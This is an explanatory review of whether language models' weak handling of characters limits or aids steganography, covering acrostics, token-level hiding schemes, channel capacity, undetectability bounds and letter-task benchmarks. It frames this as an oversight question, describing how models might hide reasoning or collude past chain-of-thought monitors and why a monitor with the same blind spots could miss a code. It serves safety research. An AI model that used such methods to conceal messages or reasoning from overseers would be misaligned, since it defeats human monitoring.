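# Does weak handling of characters limit or help language models in hiding messages?

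## Tokens, characters and hidden messages

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word or only a few letters of one. Because they don't take in text letter by letter, they long struggled to count, locate and rearrange single letters. Around 2024, it became a running joke that models able to write essays and computer code miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

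Some of the oldest ways of hiding a message in a text depend on handling individual letters, as in a poem whose lines begin with the letters of a patron's name. A model that loses track of letters should have trouble writing such a poem, which would rule out one family of secret codes. But the weakness might also help models hide messages, because developers use language models to check what other language models write, and a checker with the same weakness could miss a code that a person would spot. Or it might hardly matter, because a message can also be hidden in word choices, such as whether the model writes "big" or "large".

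The question matters because people oversee AI systems largely by reading their output. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that draws on 25 expert interviews, ties the safety of advanced AI to people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Much of what overseers read is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Some tasks are too long for a model to do without written steps. If a forbidden plan is one of these tasks and its steps never appear in the chain of thought, an overseer can argue that the model is not carrying it out. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) notes that this argument needs essentially one further premise, that the model is not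 disguising its reasoning as text about something else. Evidence that models cannot do this would supply the premise, and their weak letter skills might be part of that evidence.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) drew a conclusion of this type in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, based on models up to GPT-4. Those models lacked the capabilities that advanced hiding techniques need, so the researchers judged that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk of models secretly working together. They also found a sharp rise in skill with GPT-4. Their judgment depends on models lacking these capabilities, so it may not hold for the models of 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4.

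### From letters to numbers

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to build the list of tokens. It starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the list. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical list size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, about 30 to 40 percent of which are parts of words.

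GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and gives the model the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's. For each number, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of further numbers that training has adjusted to the contexts in which the token appears. The embedding for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "democracy" because people use "cat" and "dog" in similar contexts. An embedding reflects a token's spelling only as far as that spelling can be inferred from how people write.

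How a word is split into tokens also depends on the surrounding text. With a space in front of it, "strawberry" is a single token for GPT-4o, number 101830, according to the forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*. Capital letters and adjoining symbols change the split too, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) stresses that a model has to learn separately that all these token sequences represent one word with one spelling. Developers accept this for efficiency, since at roughly four characters per token, a text becomes about a quarter as long and the model can handle more of it at once.

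Models can still know how words are spelled, because their training data contains dictionaries, spelling lists and people spelling things out, and they memorise much of it. Readers of the forum post raised this objection, and one of them got GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, to count the r's correctly by telling it to write out the letters first. The blog also reports a correct count after the word was typed with spaces between the letters, though this trick had not always worked before. Although these are single trials by individuals, they suggest that a model can often write out a spelling and count from it, but has a harder time using the spelling without writing it down.

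### Hiding a message in ordinary text

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one. Encryption protects only the content, so a censor who can't read an encrypted letter can still see that it is encrypted and stop it. *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) makes the same distinction.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 148 methods, opens with the standard illustration of hidden messages, Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem of 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them and will cut off the exchange if anything looks odd. They need an innocent-looking letter (the cover text) that carries their plan (the payload), and a shared rule or key that lets Alice put the payload in and Bob take it out. The warden is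 the monitor, which for an AI system may be a person, a simple program or another language model.

Researchers measure the size of a hidden message in bits. A free choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a choice between two equally likely words carries one bit. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested a scheme in which each of 16 possible opening sentences stood for a different message, so each answer carried four bits.

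An acrostic, in which the first letters of successive lines spell out a word, is a character-level scheme because its letters carry the message. Medieval poets used acrostics to sign their work or flatter a patron, usually hoping that readers would notice. An acrostic becomes steganography when the writer wants most readers to miss it. Each line can carry at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and carries less in practice because some letters, such as x, rarely begin English sentences. The acrostic is one of the easier character-level codes for a language model, which needs to know only the first letter of the token that opens each line. A code built on the third letter of every second word is much harder, because the model has to know which letters each token contains and where the third letter falls when a word spans several tokens.

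A token-level scheme hides the payload in the choice among plausible tokens, regardless of their spelling. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and often several would fit. The weather could be "nice", "mild" or "lovely", for example. Sender and receiver share the same model, the same starting prompt and a rule that links candidate tokens to bits. The payload determines which candidate goes into the text, and the receiver reruns the model to recover the bits from those choices. The best of the methods that Yan and colleagues review preserve the model's probabilities exactly, so a statistical test can't distinguish the finished text from the model's ordinary output. The capacity can be large. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes using a language model to hide one text inside another that is no longer than the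 first.

In token-level schemes, the receiver gets text, not token numbers, and has to split it into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the sender's, which can make decoding fail for reasons unrelated to spelling. For a 128-bit payload, *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports failure rates of about 10 percent with Llama-2-7b, 7 percent with Qwen2.5-7b and 5 percent with Swallow-7b.

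A scheme that requires no spelling can still be far beyond a model working alone. In the methods just described, an outside program consults the model's probabilities and picks the tokens. A model that hid a message unaided would have to do the equivalent inside its own network. Motwani and colleagues list what the most secure version requires, including the model's ability to simulate its own output probabilities and to store a long random key. Simply altering a cover text requires neither.

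Formatting is a simpler way to hide messages. Schulz and colleagues used schemes that place the payload in bold type, line breaks or the length of blank spaces, and none of these requires the model to know which letters a word contains. Capitalisation is a borderline case because it changes letters, but only their size.

### Passing a message and reasoning in secret

Experiments on hidden text test at least three different behaviours. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has, such as a number in its instructions, in a cover text. In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem step by step in a format that nobody else can follow, without disguising the text as something ordinary. For example, it might keep track of a running total in a page of meaningless words, which a monitor would immediately find suspicious. Steganographic reasoning combines the two.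 The model hides the running total in what appears to be, say, an answer to a homework question, and reads its hidden notes back as it works.

The terminology is not settled. Roger and Greenblatt define encoded reasoning as reasoning that a model hides by steganography, and *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) separates communication, in which one model passes information to another, from reasoning, in which a model passes information to its future self. Its "steganographic chain-of-thought" is what Schulz and colleagues class as encoded reasoning, because the text is not disguised as being about something else. A headline that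 models "can learn steganography" may therefore refer to any of these meanings.

Success at one behaviour is weak evidence of success at the others. Schulz and colleagues found hidden messaging easier to learn than concealed reasoning. They suspect this is because concealed reasoning puts more load on a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token. A model that conceals its reasoning has to decode its last note, take the next step, encode the result and continue the cover text at the same time.

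Sending a hidden message and reasoning in a character-level code also require different letter skills. The receiver of a message may be a person or a short program that reads letters perfectly, in which case only the sender's spelling matters. A model that reasons in a character-level code has to write the letters correctly and read them back itself, without openly spelling anything out.

### Limit, help or side issue

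Weak letter skills may make it harder for a model to send hidden messages. To hide a message in an acrostic, the model has to start each line with the right letter while still sounding natural. A wrong letter corrupts the message, and an awkward word chosen to fit the letter may alert a monitor. The usual remedy is to write the letters out first, but this does not help if the monitor reads that text too.

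Such a limit may be temporary. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* notes that leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, although slight variations still caused errors in November 2025. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues trained models on 19 artificial letter tasks and found that the skills appeared suddenly and late in training, so one model's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. Researchers also disagree about why models handle letters poorly. Most attribute it to tokenization, but *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter tasks, found that the properties of tokens correlate only weakly with accuracy when models count letters. Tokens matter more when a model has to locate a letter within a word, and models do worse the longer the token that contains the letter. If the cause is insufficient training, the limit could disappear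 without any change to the tokenizer.

Good evidence that weak character handling limits message hiding would show models failing at the letter step. With the same payload and cover text, the same model should do clearly worse when the code uses letters than when it uses words. A correlation between spelling scores and hiding scores would not be enough, because stronger models tend to be better at both.

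The opposite view is that the weakness helps models hide messages, because a model monitoring the text may share it. A person can read down the first letters of a poem's lines, but a monitor model receives token numbers, as the writer does, and may not detect the first letters as a sequence. If writer and monitor were equally bad with letters, however, the code would fail even without a monitor, so the weakness helps only if the writer handles the code better than the monitor does. Several things could plausibly give the writer that advantage. It has the rule, while the monitor must infer it; it may have been trained heavily on one particular code; and the monitor is often a smaller and cheaper model.

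Anwar and colleagues propose a measure of this imbalance. They compare how much a text improves the decisions of a receiver who knows the code (I_rec) with how much it improves those of a trusted model of similar ability that does not (I_sen). Their normalised steganographic gap, 1 − I_sen / I_rec, is zero when both gain equally and one when only the receiver gains. In one test, a model tracked coin flips with four codewords. Its notes raised its own accuracy by 0.52 and that of a model that had learned only two of the codewords by 0.37, which gives a normalised gap of 0.29. Under this definition, whether a text is steganographic depends on the monitor, so a simple acrostic could be an effective code if the monitor handles letters poorly.

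To support this view, a test would have to show that a monitor misses messages hidden in letters but catches messages hidden in words, while the writer still gets the letters right. The monitor should also miss fewer of the letter-based messages when it receives the text split into single characters. The obvious countermeasure is to extract the letters with code, and a short script can collect the first letter of every line. But whoever writes the script has to know which letters to extract, and there are many possible rules for choosing them.

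Another view is that weak handling of letters matters little, because a model with a message to hide can use word choice, phrasing, formatting or the order of items in a list instead. Schulz and colleagues point to variable names in code as one such arbitrary choice in realistic transcripts of AI agents at work. Evidence for this view would be models with poor letter skills that still get messages past a competent monitor through formatting or word choice. A model that fails to disguise its reasoning even in a code made of bold type and line breaks could also support it, since spelling would not explain the failure.

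## What theory says about spelling errors and the size of a hidden message

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, treats whatever carries a message as a channel. A channel is noisy if what comes out sometimes differs from what the sender put in. An acrostic written by a language model that spells badly is a noisy channel, because when a line should begin with T and the model begins it with R, the receiver reads the wrong letter.

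Suppose that the model gets each letter right with probability p and that its errors are independent. A ten-letter message then arrives intact with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.90 if p is 0.99, 0.54 if p is 0.94 and 0.03 if p is 0.70. These values of p are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that a model could do well on a spelling test, with 94 percent of letters right, and still damage almost half of its ten-letter messages.

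A receiver may still understand a damaged message, since people can usually read a word with a typo in it. If the receiver can repair one wrong letter, the chance of success rises to 0.88 at p = 0.94, but only to 0.15 at p = 0.70. Errors may also cluster in a few messages, because some words are harder to spell than others. More messages would then arrive intact than the formula predicts.

### Repairing errors with redundancy

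A sender can protect a message by adding redundancy, extra symbols that let the receiver find and repair errors. The simplest kind is repetition. If a channel flips one bit in ten, sending every bit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent but makes the message three times as long. Sending every bit five times cuts the error rate to 0.9 percent. With repetition alone, bringing the error rate closer to zero takes more and more copies, so the rate of useful information also falls toward zero.

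Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) proves that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Above that rate, some uncertainty about the message always remains.

Shannon's own example is a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It is tempting to subtract the ten wrong bits and put the rate at 990, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. That uncertainty amounts to 81 bits per second, which leaves 919. If the channel flipped half the bits, 500 per second would still be right by chance, but the receiver would learn nothing and the capacity would be zero. For a channel that flips each bit with probability e, the capacity per use is

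C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

With 10 percent errors, about 0.53 bits per use survive.

The same reasoning works for letters. If a wrong letter is equally likely to be any of the other 25, the capacity per letter is log₂ 26 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/25), which gives the last column of this table.

| Chance that a letter is right | Chance that ten letters arrive intact | Capacity per letter |
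|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.70 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 4.57 bits |
| 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.09 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.43 bits |

At p = 0.70, a model would ruin 97 of 100 unprotected ten-letter messages but still have just over half the capacity of a perfect speller. Weak spelling therefore lowers the rate at which a model can send hidden information but does not reduce it to zero, provided the model can add the redundancy needed to correct errors.

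That condition is hard to meet. Codes that come close to capacity generally work on long blocks of symbols, and a message such as a password is short. The model also has to calculate the extra letters without writing the calculation where a monitor can read it, and each extra letter needs another line of natural-sounding cover text.

Some spelling errors may do no harm. Shannon distinguished noise, which varies, from distortion, in which the same input always produces the same output. A receiver can undo distortion as long as no two inputs produce the same output. Suppose a model hides a message in the first letters of words and always treats "knife" as beginning with n. A person reading the first letters would get a k instead of the intended n, but a second copy of the model would make the same mistake and recover the n. So consistent spelling mistakes could cancel out when a model writes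 to a copy of itself or reads its own notes, and only inconsistent ones would do harm.

### How much letters and word choices can carry

Even a model that spells perfectly can hide at most 4.7 bits in each free letter, and an acrostic has only one free letter per line, while a token-level scheme can use every word choice in the line. The amount a choice can hide is usually measured by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. For example, after the words "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8b gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 percent, so that choice can hide almost nothing. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) defines the theoretical capacity of a sentence as the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities of its tokens.

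Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, measured this entropy for three models as they continued 1,000 ten-word openings taken from web text. They found about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.6 for OPT-1.3b and 3.5 for Llama-2-7b. They also built a program that uses practically all of this entropy. Earlier methods that also leave the model's probabilities unchanged used between 39 and 98 percent, depending on the method and the model. With Llama-2-7b, the new program needs about 36 tokens, or a couple of sentences, to hide a 128-bit message, while an acrostic would need at least 28 lines.

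At 3.5 bits per token, a 20-token sentence can carry 70 bits, roughly 15 times as much as its first letter. The real ratio depends heavily on the model and the text. All three models are old, none had been trained as a chatbot, and the researchers let them choose from their entire vocabulary. According to *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025), modern models have less entropy in their token predictions, which leaves less room for a message. But a 20-token sentence would still carry more than one freely chosen letter unless the entropy fell below about 0.24 bits per token.

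The tokens of a text determine its letters, so a code that uses letters draws on the same choices as a code that uses words. As long as the text has to look statistically normal, no letter code can carry more information than the best token-level code for the same text. Spelling therefore hardly affects capacity, but it matters if letter codes are easier for a model to carry out or harder for a monitor to notice.

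### When a hidden message is undetectable

A text "looks statistically normal" in a precise sense introduced by Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. He treated the monitor's job as a choice between two explanations. Either the text came from the distribution of innocent texts, P_C, or it came from the distribution of texts with hidden messages, P_S. He measured the gap between the two by their relative entropy,

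D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. A hiding system is ε-secure if this gap is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the gap is zero, which means that the two distributions are identical. The monitor then learns nothing by reading the text and might as well guess.

The size of the gap, ε, limits how well any monitor can detect hidden messages. A monitor that never raises a false alarm misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε. At ε = 0.1, such a monitor misses at least 93 percent of messages when it judges a single text. Over 100 independent texts, the bound drops to 0.1 percent because the gaps add up. Cachin also showed that, over many texts, a monitor that accepts a fixed rate of false alarms can approach the rate at which this bound falls. A sender who writes once can therefore use a code with a larger gap than a sender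 who writes every day, for the same risk of detection.

An acrostic that carried the full 4.7 bits per line would be easy to detect by this standard, because its lines would have to begin with all 26 letters equally often, with x as common as t. To avoid this, the sender has to start lines with each letter as often as ordinary writing does, which reduces the capacity. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2007), Wang and Moulin noted that the few perfectly secure schemes known at the time had a vanishing rate, and they set out to prove that much better performance was possible. The language-model methods of the 2020s also have a high rate. When Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers to detect texts with hidden messages, the classifiers were right 48 to 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and three human judges did no better.

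Cachin warned that the definition is only as good as its description of innocent text. An encrypted message that looks like random bits is perfectly secure if prisoners normally send each other random bits, but no warden would allow that. Yan and colleagues similarly criticize current methods for matching a language model's output rather than human writing. They also point out that in experiments the text usually breaks off as soon as the hidden message is complete, which looks odd even if its statistics match.

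The first complaint is weaker when the suspect is a language model. Its innocent text is its own normal output, so text that matches its own probabilities meets the definition. However, the definition assumes that the monitor only reads the text. A monitor that rewords every text before passing it on can destroy messages carried by the wording. Messages carried by the choice of what to say may survive, and a theorem by Motwani and colleagues sets the upper limit at what that choice can carry.

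### What a model would need to be able to do

Motwani and colleagues sort ways of hiding messages into three families. The oldest is covertext modification, in which the sender alters an innocent text, for example by swapping synonyms, adding spaces or rewording lines to form an acrostic. No theorem guarantees that the message stays hidden, so the sender relies on the monitor missing the changes. The second, information-theoretic steganography, is meant to meet Cachin's standard, under which even a monitor with unlimited computing power learns nothing about whether a text contains a hidden message. The third, complexity-theoretic steganography, allows texts with and without a hidden message to differ, as long as no monitor with realistic computing power can detect the difference.

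They then list five abilities that a model would need in order to use each family by itself.

| Ability | Covertext modification | Complexity-theoretic | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing samples from its own output distribution | no | yes | yes |
| Encrypting with a shared key, or generating pseudo-random numbers | no | yes | no |
| Simulating its own output probabilities | no | no | yes |
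| Storing a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message, used only once) | no | no | yes |
| Computing a minimum entropy coupling, at least roughly | no | no | yes |

The list does not include spelling. This makes sense for the two secure families, because letters play no part in them. The first column contains only noes, but changing a cover text can still require skills that the table doesn't cover, such as spelling for an acrostic or a good vocabulary for a synonym code. Letters matter only in this first family, where the message is no longer safe once the monitor notices it.

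The secure families need randomness because a pattern in the message leaves a pattern in the text. Suppose "nice" and "mild" are equally likely in some context, and "nice" stands for 0 and "mild" for 1. If the message contains more zeros than ones, "nice" will appear too often. Encrypting the message first prevents this by making it look like a series of coin flips. The sender also has to know the probabilities of the words. If "nice" normally appears 70 percent of the time, a code that uses it half the time will stand out over many texts. A minimum entropy coupling handles such uneven cases by pairing the random-looking message with the word choices so that each keeps its own distribution, while someone with the key can learn as much as possible about the message from the words.

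A model working alone would have difficulty hiding a message while keeping the normal variety of its text. Its network calculates a probability for every token, and separate software then draws one at random. To make sure that a particular token comes out, the network would have to give it nearly all of the probability. It would then have to imitate, over many such forced choices, the variety that random draws would normally produce. It can't look up what its probabilities would have been without the message, so it has to estimate them while also working on the cover text.

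The need for randomness may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Motwani and colleagues prove that a large enough network can in principle produce random-looking numbers from its input alone. Its early layers would compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles the input so that nobody can predict the result without doing the calculation. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a network. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, could not even encrypt with a shared key without a tool for running code.

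### Programs that use a model's probabilities

Published token-level methods avoid these difficulties by using an outside program to hide and recover the message. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein hid a harsh attack on Julius Caesar in a speech praising him, and again in a recipe for roast boar. Both cover texts have as many tokens as the attack, and anyone with the key can recover the attack exactly. An open model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, was enough. On a laptop, the program took seconds to hide and recover a message as long as the paper's abstract.

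To check how plausible such texts are, Norelli and Bronstein cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each and used Llama 3 8b to calculate each one's probability. They then hid three of the posts in 100 new texts each. The new texts' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts, but on average the new texts were less probable than the posts hidden inside them. The same shift appeared with a second model, Phi-3. So the texts can pass as ordinary writing, but they don't meet Cachin's standard of perfect security. The method also depends on the message being easy to predict. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of random characters, the cover text was gibberish.

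This sensitivity to content makes it hard to give a maximum length for a hidden message. Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous (2026), in *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, ran 2,600 trials of the same method with messages of 10 to 500 tokens in ten scenarios. Each scenario used different secret prompts to set the context for the message and its cover. The method broke down at 20 tokens in the worst scenario and at 450 in the best. The researchers concluded that the limits are semantic rather than technical. Messages could be much longer in scenarios where the program mostly picked tokens that the model ranked near the top. Ten scenarios are too few to show what is typical, but the 22-fold spread makes any single figure for the method's capacity misleading. Multiplying bits per token by the length of a text can therefore overstate how much a simple method will carry.

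These results show little about what a model can do unaided, because capacity in such a system doesn't measure the model's own skill at hiding messages. Of the three models that Yan and Murawaki tested, GPT-2, from 2019, was the weakest but carried the most hidden bits per token, because its predictions are the least certain.

The results matter more for an AI agent that can run code, since it could in principle run such a program itself. Its spelling would then be irrelevant, but Yan and colleagues found that most methods require sender and receiver to run the same model with full access to its probabilities. Companies that offer models over the internet often don't give such access, and a hosted model may return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt from one run to the next. Norelli and Bronstein mention a similar problem with different types of graphics chip. A difference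 too small to affect normal use can make the hidden message unreadable.

### When the same letters form different tokens

Token-level schemes have their own spelling problem, because the receiver's tokenizer may split a text differently from the sender's program. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Yan and Murawaki, gives the example of "nobody", which the sender's program may produce as two tokens, "no" and "body", and the receiver's tokenizer may read as one. Since every later prediction depends on the tokens before it, one mismatch can spoil the rest of the message.

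Yan and Murawaki used three models to generate 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, in English, Japanese and Chinese. At 25 tokens, 4 to 9 percent of the texts split into different tokens the second time. At 400 tokens, 34 to 66 percent did. Only a fraction of a percent of the tokens were affected, but as with the ten-letter message, a small chance of error in each part adds up over the whole text. If each token has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a mismatch, about 55 percent of 400-token texts will contain at least one. The measured figure for Llama-2-7b was 53 percent.

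Existing methods can repair the fault, but they lose some security or capacity. In Yan and Murawaki's method, both sides exclude, at every step, the tokens that would not survive being turned into text and back. This made decoding fully reliable, but it changes the model's probabilities slightly, so the text is no longer perfectly secure. Another method, SyncPool, leaves the probabilities alone but reduces capacity, which falls to zero if the method has to work with the model's whole vocabulary. Yan and colleagues still list the problem as open in 2026 because no existing method combines provable security with high capacity.

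An outside program can check for such mismatches by running the tokenizer. A model without tools would have to know that "no" and "body" together spell "nobody", and that the tokenizer prefers the single token. This takes knowledge of characters, so weak spelling could interfere even with a code made entirely of word choices. That could happen only when the message leaves the model as text and another model, or a later session, tokenizes it again. Within a single chain of thought, the network reads back the same tokens it produced.

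## How well models handle characters in benchmark tests

How often a model gets a letter right depends on what it has to do with the letter. Early tests were smaller and simpler than current ones. LMentry (2023) asked mostly about the first and last letters of words, and CUTE (2024) asked models to spell common words and edit their letters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) summarizes this early work as showing that models could spell a word but failed at most tasks that required them to do something with its letters. Later benchmarks are large enough to show which operations cause the errors.

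### Counting a letter and finding it

*CharBench* consists of questions about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large collection of text. The prompt requires a bare number as the answer, so a model can't spell the word out first. Position numbering starts at zero. The seven models averaged 50.3 percent, with large differences between the four tasks.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
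|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77% | 89% | 72% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48% | 66% | 31% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese": 2 | 44% | 65% | 21% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32% | 63% | 16% |

All seven models are old, dating from 2023 or 2024, so the ranking of tasks by difficulty is more informative than the scores. Every model did best at counting how often a letter appears in a word and worst at finding the letter's last position. Picking a random position in the word would be right about 16 percent of the time, and Mistral-7B did no better.

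The counting scores probably overstate how well the models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "one" would often be right. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, removed this advantage by using equal numbers of words with one, two and three occurrences. Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters then scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. In CharBench, too, accuracy fell as the true count rose.

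Several of the weaker models also seem to have guessed positions from the wording of the question. They did better when a letter's first occurrence was near the start of the word and when its last occurrence was near the end. Guessing this way raises benchmark scores but would be useless for a code built on, say, the third letter of each word.

If different models made the same mistakes, a monitor from one developer might misread a code in the same way as a writer from another. For each pair of models, CharBench takes the questions that at least one got wrong and reports the share that both got wrong. This overlap was negligible for counting a letter but substantial for finding its last position, except in pairs with GPT-4o. However, models that get two thirds of the questions wrong will share many errors by chance. At average error rates, unrelated errors would overlap by about 51 percent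 on last positions and 13 percent on counting, so the contrast is weak evidence of shared blind spots.

### Newer and larger open models

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks. All the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained network. In five tasks, half of the questions involved English words and half involved random strings of the same lengths. In the sixth, the model was given a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and had to copy out the text between those positions.

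The table shows accuracy for the three sizes of Qwen3.5, which answered without written reasoning, and for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasoned first. Each model was given four solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50 percent on the two yes-or-no tasks, which are deciding whether a string contains a given letter and whether it is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards).

| Task | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-20B |
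|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain this letter? | 83% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 83% | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| Give the length of a string | 70% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| Pick the longest of several strings | 48% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Give the edit distance of two strings | 26% | 40% | 43% | 89% |
| Copy text between two positions | incomplete | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7% |

Larger models do better on some character tasks. Qwen3.5's accuracy at giving a string's length rises from 69.8 percent to 88.0 and then 95.8 percent as the model grows. Size helps less with edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another. GPT-OSS-20B did far better on that task than the larger Qwen model. Written reasoning alone can't explain the difference, since the other four models that used it scored only 30 to 40 percent.

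No model came close to solving the copying task. GPT-OSS-20B had the best result with four examples, 6.75 percent, and scored 7.4 percent with no examples. About a fifth of its responses with four examples contained no usable answer, but leaving those out would still put it below 9 percent. Larni and colleagues may have made the task harder than necessary by capping written reasoning at 8,192 tokens, since numbering every character would take at least 4,000 tokens for a typical English document and 7,000 for a random one. Even so, models did far worse on this task than on the others, and a model that can give a word's length almost perfectly may be unable to identify the thousandth character in a text.

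### Are tokens to blame?

Results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict on the cause of these errors. For letter counting, CharBench found an average correlation of only −0.05 between a word's number of tokens and accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Larni and colleagues, however, attribute most of the differences they found between English words and random strings to tokenization.

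Larni and colleagues base their case on two differences between random strings and English words. Tokens in the random strings averaged 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 in the English words, because tokenizers have few long tokens for rare letter sequences. Qwen3.5-9B also gave the correct length for 97 percent of the random strings but only 79 percent of the English words, which would make sense if the model has trouble identifying the letters in long tokens. They also found that accuracy on English words fell as the number of tokens rose. With no examples and no written reasoning, models gave the correct length for 97.7 percent of one-token words but only 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens.

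Models tend to do worse on English words that have more tokens. Puzzlingly, they do better on random strings than on English words, even though random strings have more tokens per character.

Word length probably explains much of the puzzle. An English word with six tokens is usually long and rare, while one-token words such as "getter" are short and common. Larni and colleagues did not hold length constant when they sorted words by token count, so the falling accuracy may be due to length or rarity. The same problem affects their finding that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, because four tokens hold roughly 13 letters of English but only 8 of a random string.

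The comparison at equal length is sounder, and it favours short tokens. But random strings differ from words in other ways too. For instance, a model might guess the length of a familiar word but work through an unfamiliar string more carefully. Across all tasks and settings, only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and 23 of those favoured random strings. In many of the other 172, scores were near 100 percent on both kinds of string, which left little room for a difference.

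The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, measured the length of English words more accurately than that of random strings, at 75.5 against 64.0 percent. With so many comparisons, this difference could be chance, but it could also reflect a trade-off. To measure a string, a model has to know the length of each token and add the lengths up. The short tokens in random strings have lengths that are easier to know, but there are more of them to add, and a small model may fail at the addition.

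A word can have more tokens because it is longer, which makes CharBench's tasks harder, or because its tokens are shorter, which may make the tasks easier. A near-zero correlation between token count and accuracy could therefore result from two effects that cancel out. On all four tasks, accuracy was lower for words with more letters per token, with average correlations between −0.13 and −0.22. The strongest correlation with any property in the analysis was −0.26, between GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a letter's last position and the length of the token containing that letter. This accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in whether the answer was right.

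The benchmarks also use similar names for tasks that measure different things. In CharBench's counting task, a model counts how often one letter occurs, so it needs to know what each token contains. Larni and colleagues' counting task requires only the length of each token, because the model counts every character in the string. Tokenization could easily matter more for one task than the other.

A direct test would split the same word into tokens in different ways and compare the answers. Earlier researchers tried this by putting separators between the letters, and reached opposite conclusions. CharBench avoids the method because separators also make the input longer and less like the text in a model's training data. Hou and colleagues note that models that read text in smaller units still struggle with letter tasks, so removing tokens does not solve the problem by itself. The best explanation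 of the evidence is that long tokens make letters harder to use, but that word length, the operation and the model's training matter at least as much.

### Working through the letters in writing

Written reasoning lets a model spell a word out before answering. Larni and colleagues compared models with and without it, but only Qwen3.6-27B allows a clean comparison. With four examples, reasoning raised its accuracy on string length from 98 to 100 percent but lowered its accuracy on palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 percent, mostly because the model failed to recognise real palindromes. With no examples, reasoning raised its accuracy on palindromes from 91.9 to 95.5 percent.

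Their other comparisons are hard to interpret. Gemma4-31B scored about the same in reasoning and non-reasoning modes on most tasks, but the researchers logged zero reasoning tokens for it. They also logged zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only in reasoning mode, so the log may be faulty. DeepSeek-R1-32B seems to have gained a lot from reasoning, but it still reasoned in its supposed non-reasoning mode, where nearly 38 percent of its responses contained no readable answer.

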